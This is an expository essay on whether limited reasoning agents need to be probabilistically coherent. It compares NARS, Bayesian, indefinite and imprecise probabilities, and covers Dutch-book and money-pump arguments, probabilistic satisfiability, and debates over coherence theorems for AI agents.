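Every belief in NARS rests on its own body of evidence, and the system doesn't try to fit one probability distribution to all of them. Wang compares each statement to a separate small probability distribution with its own background knowledge. This saves a great deal of work, because when new evidence about crows arrives, NARS can revise one belief without changing the others. A fully coherent agent would have to adjust its credence in everything connected with crows.

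The drawback is that two beliefs can conflict until NARS considers them together. It then pools them if their evidence is separate. If the evidence overlaps, NARS keeps the belief with the higher confidence, because pooling would count some of the evidence twice and the system lacks the resources to trace what each piece contributed.

In classical logic, a single contradiction implies every statement. This does not happen in NARS, because its main inference rules combine two premises only if they share a term, so conflicting beliefs about crows produce no conclusion about the price of tea. Wang argues in *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence* that people wrongly assume a reasoning system must either derive everything from consistent axioms or be arbitrary. A system that keeps learning from its environment can contain contradictions and still follow justified rules.

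Separate evaluation does cost money at the betting table, though. To choose between options, NARS combines frequency and confidence into one number, which Wang describes as the system's betting rate when it is not allowed to abstain:

e = c × (f − 1/2) + 1/2.

With no evidence, e is 1/2, and it moves towards the frequency as confidence grows. Wang notes that the values for a statement and its negation must add up to 1 to avoid a Dutch book, and they do. But this protects the system only when there are two possibilities. Suppose it has seen four sparrows, two finches and four other birds at a feeder. With k = 1, its betting rate is 0.409 for "the next bird is a sparrow", 0.227 for "a finch" and 0.591 for "a sparrow or a finch". If each ticket pays $1 when its statement is true, an opponent could sell the system the first two tickets for about $0.636, buy the third for $0.591, and make about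 4.5 cents whichever bird came next. After a thousand birds in the same proportions, the profit would be about 0.05 cents.

Goertzel raised a different problem on the AGI list in September 2008. If Ben and a stranger have each written a book on AGI, that is weak evidence that the stranger is Ben. If the only information is that both are odd, the evidence ought to be much weaker, because there are far more odd people than AGI authors. NARS gave both cases a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.45. Goertzel's own probabilistic logic used Bayes' rule and gave a much higher value to the book case.

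Wang answered that NARS had not been given the number of odd people. Once it had the information that there were about a hundred AGI authors and a million odd people, it would derive frequencies of 0.01 and 0.000001, each with a confidence of about 0.81, and would use these instead of its earlier guesses. He conceded that NARS does not always give better results than a probabilistic system, but claimed that it requires fewer assumptions, because a probabilistic system could not have concluded anything without population figures, real or made up.

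That is an advantage only if the early guesses are useful. Under the formula for e, the uninformed system should bet at 0.72 that the odd stranger is Ben. Even the informed one should bet at about 0.10, although the frequency is one in a million, because moderate confidence pulls the number back towards 1/2. Better population figures would help, but as long as the system is only 0.9 confident that the stranger is odd, the betting rate can't fall below 0.05. Even a made-up prior would do better, as long as it took into account that there are a lot of people in the world.

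Such comparisons would not have troubled Wang much, since Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, holds that anyone who can get an optimal solution should use it, and that AI is for the cases where they can't.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians can use more than one number to describe a belief. The agent that has never seen the coin can spread its credence over every possible long-run frequency of heads, from 0 to 1. If it does so evenly, its credence in heads is 1/2 on the first toss, but 2/3 on the second toss given heads on the first. For the agent that has seen a thousand tosses, both numbers are very close to 1/2. The distribution therefore reflects the amount of evidence through its conditional probabilities.

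The same method handles eight positive cases in ten and four in five. An agent that starts from an even spread and has seen w+ positive cases in w has a credence of (w+ + 1) / (w + 2) that the next will be positive. This gives 0.75 for eight in ten and 0.71 for four in five. If five negative cases follow, the credences fall to 0.53 and 0.42, so the belief with more evidence moves less. The agent pools separate evidence by adding up the cases, as NARS does. With k set to 2, Wang's betting rate equals the agent's credence.

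Wang knew of similar replies from the computer scientists Peter Cheeseman and Judea Pearl. Cheeseman proposed measuring the stability of a belief by a standard deviation, a common measure of spread. Wang objected that when all tests give the same result, the standard deviation of the results is 0 after two tests and still 0 after a hundred, although confidence should have grown. This objection applies to the spread of the results but not to the spread of the agent's credence over the unknown frequency, which shrinks from 0.19 after two positive cases to about 0.01 after a hundred.

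He also argued that a probability about a probability makes sense only if there is a real probability to estimate, and that a system always open to new evidence can't assume the frequency will ever settle. If the second-order probability is itself an estimate, it would seem to need a third-order one, and so on. De Finetti had answered this long before by proving that an agent which considers the order of an endless series of cases irrelevant will have the same credences as if it were uncertain about a fixed frequency, even if it doesn't believe one exists. NARS also ignores order when it pools evidence, so drifting frequencies are as much of a problem for Wang's rule as for the simple Bayesian one.

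Wang's better answer returns to implicit conditions. Pearl measured confidence by how much a credence could change as further facts came in, but this covers only facts already in the agent's distribution. Wang (2011), in *Formalization of Evidence*, still maintained that a system open to new evidence needs at least two numbers for each belief. Michaud (2025), in *Attempt to overcome difficulties with implicit knowledge in Bayesian updates?*, asked him about the problem on a NARS discussion group, using the example of a die that turns out to have a seventh outcome. Wang replied that the distribution can't easily be repaired locally. It gave all its probability to six outcomes, so somebody has to define a new one.

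Another member of the group, Christopher Hong, objected that in some fields the possibilities hardly change. A camera always produces the same grid of coloured points, and new objects are new combinations of them. Wang answered that the English alphabet is also fixed but the stock of English words is not, and a system makes its decisions about words. This example supports him less than he supposed, because a model that assigns probabilities letter by letter gives some probability to every word that anyone could coin. However, nothing guarantees that the model will connect a new word sensibly with its other beliefs. A Bayesian with unlimited resources could have prepared for every connection in advance. For an agent that can't, Wang has a good case that some learning must happen outside Bayes' rule, though this does not show that the NARS formulas are the right replacement.

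### Goertzel's indefinite probabilities

Goertzel accepted that one number was often not enough but wanted to stay within probability theory. *Indefinite Probabilities for General Intelligence* (Iklé, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2006) presented his alternative. In a message the following January, Goertzel explained that an indefinite probability gives the probability b that the system's probability estimate will lie between L and U after N more observations.

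Suppose an agent starts by treating all possible frequencies as equally likely, sees eight positive cases in ten, and expects ten more observations. The probability that its estimate will then lie between 0.64 and 0.86 is 0.94. If it had seen four positive cases in five instead, the interval with that probability would be wider, from 0.53 to 0.88. The width of the interval serves the same purpose as Wang's confidence.

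Wang's and Goertzel's approaches are more alike than their long argument suggests. Both intervals describe what the system's own estimate may be in the near future, not where some true probability lies, so part of Wang's objection to second-order probabilities does not apply to Goertzel's proposal. But to calculate the probability b, the system needs a prior over its future observations, which here was the even spread. Wang's range of frequencies needs no prior, because it covers every possible result of the next k units of evidence.

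Goertzel called his intervals a more sophisticated version of an approach that the economist John Maynard Keynes suggested and the statistician Peter Walley developed. In Walley's theory of imprecise probabilities, an agent has a lower probability for A, which is the most it will pay for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, and an upper probability, which is the least it will sell one for. At prices in between, it neither buys nor sells. Philosophers often describe the same beliefs as a set of probability distributions, as Elkin does in a dissertation on disagreement, complete ignorance and inductive reasoning. The lower probability is then the smallest value that any distribution in the set assigns to A, and the upper probability is the largest.

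Walley's way of learning from repeated cases gives the same range of frequencies as NARS. It uses every prior that counts for as much as s observed cases. If a prior's expected frequency is t, then after m positive cases in n the agent's credence is (m + s × t) / (n + s). As t runs from 0 to 1, the credence runs from m / (n + s) to (m + s) / (n + s), which is Wang's range with s in place of k. Wang remarks that the two theories lead to the same decisions wherever both apply. They differ in inference, because Walley reasons mainly within one model of the world and NARS combines beliefs from many separate ones.

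### Refusing a sure gain

In the message in which he called probability theory a sanity check, Yudkowsky granted that an agent which buys below one number and sells above a higher one is safe from Dutch books, as long as the interval between the two numbers always contains the correct Bayesian value. But he thought intervals had a definite disadvantage, because the agent would refuse some sets of bets that would together guarantee it a profit.

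Suppose an agent will pay at most $0.30 for a ticket that returns $1.00 if A is true, and at most $0.40 for a ticket that returns $1.00 if A is false. If someone offers it each ticket for $0.45, it will refuse both. The pair costs $0.90 and always returns $1.00, so the agent has turned down a certain gain of $0.10.

Any gap between the two prices creates such an opportunity. Paying $0.40 for the ticket on not-A is equivalent to selling a ticket on A for $0.60, so this agent's interval for A runs from 0.3 to 0.6. If an opponent offers the tickets at just over $0.30 and just over $0.40, the agent will refuse both and pass up a sure profit of almost $0.30, the full width of the interval. Yudkowsky was right about the arithmetic, and such offers also arise outside betting. A farmer may reject one crop because it is profitable only in wet years and another because it is profitable only in dry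 ones, even though planting a field of each would earn a profit every year.

An agent with a precise credence never refuses both tickets at $0.45. It buys the first if its credence in A is above 0.45 and the second if its credence in A is below 0.55, and every credence meets at least one of these conditions. However, it may not secure the ten cents. With a credence of 0.8, it buys only the ticket on A, expects to gain $0.35, and loses $0.45 if A is false. The objection to the interval agent is that it buys neither ticket when every precise agent would buy at least one.

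The natural reply is that the agent should consider both tickets together. The pair is worth exactly $1.00 under every probability distribution in its set, whatever the probability of A, so the agent will pay $0.90 for it. The agent then has to give up the package principle from the Dutch book argument, since it values the pair at more than the $0.70 it would pay for the tickets separately, but that principle was doubtful anyway. A limited agent will find it harder to notice which of many offers belong together, and it adopted intervals partly to avoid that kind of work.

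### Bets offered one after another

In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga ruled out the simple version of this reply by imagining the bets offered in sequence. The agent is offered the first ticket, decides, and a moment later is offered the second. It knows from the start that both offers are coming, and it cares only about money. Elga argued that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both tickets, and that theories of imprecise credence have no good way to forbid refusing both.

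Elga rejected answers such as adding a rule that an agent which has refused the first ticket must buy the second, because the earlier refusal makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. An agent that never heard about the first ticket would have the same money, beliefs and offer, and it is hard to see why only one of the two agents should have to accept.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied in 2014 that Elga's conditions on rationality were too strong, and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable series of choices. For example, suppose a cautious agent thinks ahead and judges each position by the lowest expected value that any distribution in its set gives. If it already holds the ticket on A, its position is worth $0.30 at worst. Buying the other ticket for $0.45 would guarantee it $1.00, or $0.55 after the payment, so it will buy. Knowing this at the first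 offer, it can see that buying leads to a sure profit of $0.10 and refusing leads to nothing, so it buys the first ticket too. Its second choice depends on what it owns at that point, not on its past.

The method works only because the agent expects the second offer. If the second offer is a surprise, the agent refuses the first ticket, finds the second too expensive by itself, and misses the gain. A precise agent doesn't need this foresight, which matters a lot for agents that can't predict what they will meet next.

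Another answer is to settle on a single number whenever a decision is due. Sarah Moss argued in 2015 that people with imprecise credences are like someone in a moral dilemma, who can reasonably make up their mind one way and later change it. Changing one's mind between the two tickets might lose the sure gain, but she denied that this is always irrational. Wang's betting rate is a mechanical way to settle, since it is the midpoint of the range of frequencies. An agent that uses the midpoint of 0.3 and 0.6 values the ticket on A at $0.45 and the ticket on not-A at $0.55, so it buys the second without needing to look ahead. But when there are more than two possibilities, its betting rates may not add up, and the opponent who sold it tickets on sparrows and finches can profit from it again.

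## Consistency in single actions and coherence of the whole agent

An agent that settles on a number each time it faces a bet can have a good reason for every price and still lose money on the whole set, as NARS does with its tickets on sparrows and finches. Whether such an agent is consistent depends on how many of its beliefs and choices one considers together. A small group of beliefs or choices is locally consistent if some probability distribution fits the group, along with some utility function if the group includes choices. Global coherence requires one distribution and one utility function to fit all of the agent's beliefs and choices together.

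A single choice is almost always consistent. Taking an umbrella fits any credence in rain above a certain level, which depends on how much the person minds getting wet. Conflicts appear only between choices. *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* (2022), an essay on what makes minds effective, describes someone holding an object that is heavier on one side. Their hand muscles adjust to keep it from slipping. Later the person judges it by its symmetrical look and pushes it too far over the edge of a table, and it falls. The grip fits only a high credence that the object is lopsided, and the push fits only a low one, although no new evidence arrived in between.

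### Beliefs that fit together only in pairs

Suppose three lamps, A, B and C, are each either on or off. An agent has a credence of 0.9 that A and B differ, 0.9 that B and C differ, and 0.9 that A and C differ. It could easily end up with these credences if it had only seen the lamps two at a time, on different days. Any two of these credences are consistent. For example, the first two fit a distribution in which A and C each differ from B with probability 0.9, independently of each other.

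The third belief is inconsistent with the other two. If A and C differ, then B must match one of them. B has a 0.1 probability of matching A and a 0.1 probability of matching C, so the probability that A and C differ can't be more than 0.2. The agent's betting prices are also inconsistent, and they guarantee a loss. With three lamps and only two states, at least two lamps must match, so at most two of the three pairs can differ. If the agent pays $0.90 for a ticket on each pair, it spends $2.70 and gets back at most $2.00. In 2005, Yudkowsky warned Goertzel that Novamente would be vulnerable to such a set of bets if its odds broke the laws of probability.

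Checking larger groups of beliefs helps, but no fixed size is always enough. For example, an agent considering a hundred yes-or-no questions in a row might be certain that each has the same answer as the next, and also that the first and last have different answers. Any ninety-nine of these hundred beliefs are consistent, but all hundred together are not.

An agent that finds a conflict also may not know which belief to change, because the laws of probability allow several repairs. If it keeps its first two beliefs about the lamps, it has to lower the third to 0.2 or less. If it keeps the last two, it has to lower the first instead. It could also lower all three to 2/3.

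The general problem of deciding whether any probability distribution fits a list of credences is called probabilistic satisfiability. The obvious method is to treat the probability of each combination of answers as an unknown and look for values that match the credences, but with many questions there are far too many unknowns to write down. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest problems in NP.

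Deciding whether any probability distribution fits an agent's credences is at least as hard as the logic puzzle that Cooper turned into a Bayesian network. If the agent has a credence of 1 in each of several formulas, a distribution fits them only if some combination of answers makes all the formulas true. The problem is in NP because, if any distribution fits m credences, there is one that gives a positive probability to at most m + 1 combinations. That distribution is short to write down and quick to check. The problem is still NP-complete when every belief is about whether two lamps differ.

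A designer can avoid this check by storing one distribution, for example as a Bayesian network, and calculating every credence from it. The agent will then be coherent as long as the calculations are exact, but exact calculation in a large network can be as impractical as the check.

### What Goertzel asked for

Goertzel seems to have wanted something weaker than global coherence. On the AGI list, Loosemore quoted a message in which Goertzel considered how a system with limited resources could produce "probabilistically sensible patterns of action-selection". The phrase describes the system's actions rather than the numbers inside it. But Goertzel did not specify whether "patterns" meant a few related choices or everything the system ever does.

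He was more definite about reasoning. In *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues (2008) describe the reasoning system they built for Novamente. They wanted it to agree with probability theory where the theory gives a solution with reasonable effort and on plausible assumptions, and to use other heuristics elsewhere. This standard applies to one case at a time. Their list of requirements does not say that all of the system's conclusions must fit a single probability distribution.

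One of their rules shows how conclusions can conflict under such a standard. To get from A to C by way of B, the system can use a formula equivalent to

P(C | A) = P(C | B) × P(B | A) + P(C | not-B) × P(not-B | A).

This is correct if A makes no further difference to C once we know whether B is true. Suppose that half the voters in a town are under forty, half own their homes, and half support a new road. Support is 90% among voters under forty and 10% among older voters. It is 10% among homeowners and 90% among voters who don't own their homes. Among the town's teachers, 90% are under forty and 90% own their homes. If the system uses age, it estimates that 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of teachers support the road. If it uses home ownership, it estimates 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.

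The figures themselves are coherent as long as teachers make up no more than an eighth of the voters. The conflict comes from the two independence assumptions, which can't both be true. The system's revision rule merges separate estimates according to how much evidence each has, but only after the system has made them. Goertzel and colleagues found that the number of possible chains of reasoning grew unacceptably fast, so they used heuristics to decide which to follow. A system that reasoned only from age would act on the 82% estimate without discovering the conflict.

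### When local checks are enough

Whether local consistency leads to global coherence depends on how the beliefs are connected. The first two beliefs about the lamps form a chain from A to B to C, and the third closes the chain into a loop. If an agent's beliefs about pairs of facts form a chain or a branching tree with no loops, and agree about each fact they share, one distribution always fits them all. One can construct it by starting from one pair and adding one fact at a time.

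The AI researcher John Wentworth looks at favourable cases of this kind in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*. A cache is a store of results that a program keeps to avoid calculating them again. Suppose it holds the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Anyone who finds the entries 3, 5 and 11 in a row can tell, without checking the rest of the cache, that at least one of them is wrong. If the first two entries are correct and every later one is the sum of the two before it, the entire list is correct.

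Wentworth's main example is closer to an agent with a goal. A player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns. On each turn, the player chooses one of four moves:

- add 2
- subtract 1
- double the number if it is a multiple of 5, and otherwise leave it alone
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

A move that would take the number outside the range has no effect. Only the final number earns points, according to a fixed list. For each number n and time t, the player keeps a table of the best final score still within reach, written V(n, t). The entries have to satisfy

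V(n, t) = the highest V(m, t + 1) over all the numbers m that one move can reach from n.

This is an example of a Bellman equation. The four moves from 23 lead to 25, 22, 23 and 70, so the entry for 23 at time 5 must equal the highest of those four numbers' entries at time 6.

There are more than a million possible sequences of ten moves, but checking the table takes only a thousand small comparisons. If every comparison holds and the last column matches the list of points, the whole table is correct, because each column determines the one before it. A player who always moves to the number with the highest entry will then get the best possible score without comparing complete sequences.

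The player's goal affects only the last column, and the equations linking the columns are the same for every goal. Wentworth concludes that an agent whose values break these equations doesn't maximise any utility function over final outcomes, which is a little too strong. Adding 5 to every entry at time 6 would break the equations between times 5 and 6 but would not change any move, because the options would all rise by the same amount.

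Wentworth avoids this problem when he looks at choices instead of stored values. Suppose an agent always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. If these choices reflect real preferences, the agent must value the carrot more than the cookie, the pizza more than the carrot, and the cookie more than the pizza, which is impossible. The choices fit a utility function only if the agent values all three equally. His examples leave out uncertainty and approximation. He expects the results to hold roughly for agents that are roughly coherent, but he does not prove it.

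A Bellman equation also assumes that the agent's description of its present situation includes everything that affects what can happen next. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) question this assumption in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*. They use "coherence" in a different sense, to mean a good fit between an agent and its surroundings, but their criticism of the equation is relevant here. One of their examples is a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a museum's address in a notebook. Writing the address down brings no immediate reward. If an agent's table has the same entry whether or not the notebook contains the address, comparing entries can't show why writing it down was worthwhile. Harutyunyan and colleagues observe that the classical equation treats such hidden differences as noise.

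### Local rules without an overseer

Yudkowsky has argued that a limited mind can be coherent to a useful degree even though no part of it checks the whole. *Agency and Coherence* quotes his comparison with arithmetic, in which someone who takes many correct steps reaches a true statement about numbers, although nothing in their head compared each step with all the numbers. His example for choices is an agent that trades five apples on Monday for something it exchanges for two oranges on Tuesday, then trades the oranges for four apples, losing one apple overall. Training that discourages such losses makes the agent's separate habits fit together better. Yudkowsky calls the result an imperfect shadow of a higher structure, utility.

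For trades, he is right that no overseer is necessary. An agent that keeps a single money value for each good and works out every exchange from those values can't lose by trading in a circle. With a hundred goods, it needs a hundred values instead of 4,950 exchange rates. The comparison is less convincing for uncertain beliefs. In arithmetic, a valid step from true statements always leads to another true one. But the two estimates of the teachers' support contradicted each other, even though both came from a sensible rule and coherent figures.

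### Two consistent agents that should not merge

Combining agents can create the same difficulty, even if each is fully coherent. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), a message to SL4, describes two AIs that find a locked safe. Each try at the combination costs $1. The contents are worth 3 units of utility to each AI, and the best other use of a dollar is worth 2. The AIs have different priors, so each is 90% sure of a different combination.

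If the AIs stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, from trying its own guess, which is more than the 2 from leaving the safe alone. If they merge into one Bayesian agent whose prior is the average of theirs, that agent gives each guess a probability of 0.45. It expects only 1.35 from a try, so it leaves the safe alone. Each AI therefore expects to lose 0.7 by merging in this way, so neither would agree to it.

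As a group, however, the separate AIs are open to a sure loss. At most one of their guesses can be right, so together they give up 4 units of utility for contents worth at most 3. Nau and McCardle (1990) proved in *Coherent Behavior in Games* that a group avoids being used as a money pump in this way exactly when its strategies have some chance of occurring in a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a shared signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by ignoring the recommendation.

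In Dai's other example, one AI wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips, and another wants the same for staples. Suppose a merged agent would have an 80% chance of achieving the first goal if it tried, and a 78% chance of achieving the second. If it values both goals equally, it will always make paperclips, so the staple AI will refuse to merge. Choosing the goal by coin toss would give each AI about a 40% chance of success. But an agent that maximises expected utility can't prefer the toss to both of its possible outcomes, because the value of the toss is their average.

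The two AIs could solve this problem by tossing the coin first and then building a perfectly coherent agent that pursues only the winner's goal. The safe example is harder to resolve because the AIs disagree about the facts and each expects to gain by acting on its own prior. Dai took the examples as a sign that AIs need not be constrained by Bayesian rationality. These examples at least show that agents can sometimes have good reasons, by their own standards, to avoid becoming one coherent agent.

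### The argument from exploitation

In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky asks why the best way of reasoning about a messy world should have neat mathematical properties at all. One common answer is that incoherent agents lose things they value, so capable agents will become coherent. Bales sets out a version of this argument that starts from four conditions on an agent's preferences:

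- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough, and keep B if the chance of C is high enough.

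An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility. To complete the argument, one must show that breaking any of them leaves the agent open to a series of trades that guarantees a loss, and that advanced AI systems will avoid such losses.

The first step fails for continuity. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson finds compelling arguments of this kind only for the other three conditions. An agent that breaks continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on. This is not a guaranteed loss, though it may look foolish, because the disaster might otherwise have happened. Bales suggests that an AI that gave infinite weight to some kinds of suffering might behave this way.

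Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, makes a broader objection. Writers on AI had often cited theorems as proof that any agent which can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley argues that none of these theorems proves this. The best-known one, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent which meets conditions like the four above can be represented as maximising expected utility, but dominated strategies are not part of the theorem.

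Much of the disagreement is about completeness. Suppose an agent can't rank a week in Rome against a week of hiking, and still can't when Rome costs £10 more. It starts with a ticket to Rome, swaps it for the hike because it prefers neither, and then pays £10 to swap back, which leaves it with the same holiday and £10 less.

Thornley's answer is a rule that the agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule will refuse the second swap, even though it still can't rank the two holidays. One critic replied that by always keeping the hike in this situation, the agent has in effect formed the missing preference. But the same agent might make the opposite choice if it had started with a cheaper hike and swapped that for Rome at the higher price. Its choice then depends on what it has given up, so no fixed ranking of the two holidays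 fits every case. The drawback for a limited agent is that it has to remember the options it rejected.

Another policy, swapping only for something definitely better, needs no such memory. The agent would keep its original ticket to Rome and avoid the loss, but it could miss a gain, such as an offer of Rome at £10 less than the original price that it would get only by first accepting the hike.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* compared Thornley's title to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because someone can reject their assumptions. Thornley replied that he was using earlier authors' definition. Thornley is right that the theorems alone don't prove what people have claimed for them. But an argument that combines them with money pumps might still work, and Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to predict behaviour.

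### Whether capable agents will avoid exploitation

The second step, from the danger of losses to the behaviour of real AI systems, is an empirical prediction. Bales doubts it partly because successful organisations are often exploitable. Suppose a company's board has three members, who rank three plans as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
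| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A company board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if each member's ranking is transitive. Many companies make decisions this way despite strong competition, presumably because the risk from such cycles is small or voting has other advantages.

Someone can exploit an AI's circular preferences only if they know about them, want to exploit them and can offer the right trades. Such a person could often use fraud, threats or better information instead, and consistent preferences don't protect against those. Making an agent consistent also takes effort that could have gone into teaching it about financial markets, for example. An AI that improves its own successors might even have a reason to keep a cycle. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it could remove the cycle by building a successor that prefers A to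 C. But the successor would then pay to replace C with A, which the original AI considers a change for the worse.

There is still some pressure towards coherence. *Agency and Coherence* describes a hypothetical population of simple replicators with random reflexes. Some repeatedly undo their own work, so they reproduce less than those whose reflexes all push towards useful results. The pressure increases once coherent agents begin to exploit the others. Most machine-learning models train alone, so this pressure is weaker for them.

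A comment on the post shows how it could be outweighed. Suppose one agent never makes an inconsistent step and takes one unit of time per step, while another takes 0.99 units but makes a mistake on 1% of its steps. The faster agent has a slightly better than even chance of completing 68 steps without a mistake, and whenever it does, it finishes first. In longer tasks, it will usually make at least one mistake. So even in this simple race, the better design depends on the length of the task.

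Bales ends up with the weaker prediction that development will tend to push AI systems towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations they meet often and in those where exploitation is a serious risk. This is plausible, but an agent could fit the prediction even if its choices were consistent within each familiar kind of situation and conflicted from one kind to another.

### Utilities over whole histories

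Even if we could predict that an agent would be perfectly coherent, we could infer little about its behaviour without some limit on what it could value. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. These trades could be coherent, despite appearing to waste three pennies, if the agent values having a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. More generally, any behaviour is optimal under a utility function that gives a high score to exactly what the agent does and zero to everything else.

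The same trick works on Wentworth's table of values. Suppose the entry for 23 at time 5 is 60, but the best entry it can lead to is 50. A reward of 10 for having 23 at time 5 removes the error. A comment under *Coherence of Caches and Agents* shows that rewards at each step can justify any table, which is why Wentworth considers only utilities over final outcomes. With that restriction, the cycle of cookie, carrot and pizza does conflict with every utility function that ranks the three differently.

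But the restriction excludes many reasonable goals. Another commenter gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also to act with honour and integrity along the way. Two plans that leave Bob equally free of debt are not equally good for him if one involves cheating his creditors. Bob could plan well for years without maximising any utility function over his final situation. Bales proposes looking for evidence about what AI systems are likely to value, for example from current training methods or a tendency towards simple goals. Predictions about their behaviour then depend mainly on that evidence, since coherence alone is compatible with anything an agent might do.

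## Whether moving closer to consistency makes an agent better

An agent with limited resources and many connected beliefs is unlikely to be perfectly coherent, so its designer has to decide whether making it more coherent is worth the computing power. Goertzel's question assumes that one can measure how close a system's reasoning comes to probability theory, and that closer is better. The philosopher Lyle Zynda defended the second assumption in 1996 by comparing coherence to the specification a machinist works from. No lathe produces a perfect cylinder, but machinists still aim for one because a rounder part usually fits better. The comparison holds for agents only if more coherent credences also work better.

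### Measuring inconsistency

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane measured an agent's inconsistency by how much a bookmaker can be sure of winning from it. They divided the agent's sure loss by the size of the bets, because a bookmaker who doubles every bet doubles the loss without any change in the agent's beliefs. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* works through a version that divides by the total stakes, counting $1 for each $1 ticket. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A would buy a $1 ticket on each for a total of $1.20 and collect $1.00, losing $0.20, a ratio of 0.1. If both credences were 0.2, it would sell the two tickets for $0.40 and pay out $1.00, losing $0.60, a ratio of 0.3. The agent's degree of inconsistency is the highest ratio that any set of bets can reach.

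Another approach measures the distance to the nearest coherent credences. The nearest coherent pair to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). Each credence has to move by 0.1, so the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02.

These two measures can rank the same agents in opposite orders. Suppose another agent has a credence of 0.15 in each of ten horses, exactly one of which will win a race. It would pay $1.50 for ten tickets and get back $1.00. It loses $0.50 on stakes of $10, a ratio of 0.05, so by this measure it is half as inconsistent as the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6. But its nearest coherent credences are 0.1 for each horse, at a squared distance of 10 × 0.05², or 0.025, so by the distance measure it is the more inconsistent of the two. Which agent is closest to probability theory therefore depends on the measure chosen, just as which agent is most intelligent depends on how the goals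 are weighted.

An agent with many connected beliefs would also struggle to calculate either measure. Both are 0 exactly when some probability distribution fits all the credences, and deciding whether such a distribution exists is NP-complete. In practice, a designer can measure inconsistency only in small groups of beliefs.

### Sure improvements and gambles

Testing whether less inconsistency is better also requires a measure of accuracy. A common one is squared error, the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth value of its proposition, which is 1 if true and 0 if false. For credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, the error is 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52, whichever of the two is true. The table compares this error with those of some other credences the agent could move to.

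| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Sure loss per dollar staked | Error if A is true | Error if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Moving from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) lowers the error by 0.02 whether or not A is true. The pair (0.9, 0.1) is equally consistent, but if A is false, its error is more than three times the original error. It beats the original credences on average only if A has a more than 69% chance of being true. The pair (0.7, 0.45) is also closer to consistency than (0.6, 0.6) by both measures, but its error is larger if A is false, so moving closer to consistency doesn't always make credences more accurate.

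In 2017, the philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel proved that, for a broad class of accuracy measures, an agent that moves its credences in a straight line towards the nearest coherent ones becomes more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be. Accuracy improves from the first step, so the agent benefits even if it never becomes fully coherent. Other research had suggested that approximating coherence makes an agent less exposed to Dutch books, but it was unclear whether any one way of moving towards coherence could bring both benefits. De Bona and Staffel showed in *Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?* (2018) that one can. The first three rows of the table show a simple case, in which the sure loss and the error both fall at each step.

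This is the best support for Zynda's comparison, but the guaranteed gain can be small. Here it is 0.02, which equals the squared distance to the nearest coherent pair and is less than 4% of the original error. If the agent instead looked for evidence and ended up with credences of 0.8 and 0.2 that matched the real chances, its average error would be 0.32. A designer with limited computing power has to compare the benefits of correcting incoherence and gathering evidence. Finding the nearest coherent credences is also at least as hard as checking whether the agent is coherent, so for a large set of beliefs, the agent may be unable to find the guaranteed improvement even though it exists.

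### Two errors that cancel

In their 1956 theory of the second best, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster argued that when one condition for an optimum can't be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse. A standard example is a monopolist whose factory pollutes a river. The monopolist keeps output low to keep prices high, which also limits the pollution. If nobody can tax or restrict the pollution, bringing in competitors will increase output and may do more harm than good.

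The same thing can happen in reasoning. Suppose an agent reads a report in two newspapers and has no time to find out that both copied it from the same agency. The report is nine times as likely to appear if some hypothesis is true as if it is false, so an agent starting from even odds should end up at 9 to 1, a credence of 0.9. This agent counts the report twice, but it also underrates news reports and multiplies its odds by only 3 each time, so it still reaches the correct 9 to 1. If the designer fixes only the underrating, the agent will reach 81 to 1, a credence of almost 0.99, and will be badly overconfident even though it follows Bayesian reasoning in one more respect.

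De Bona and Staffel's result avoids this problem because it applies to moving all the credences together towards a particular target. A designer who repairs one fault at a time has no such guarantee.

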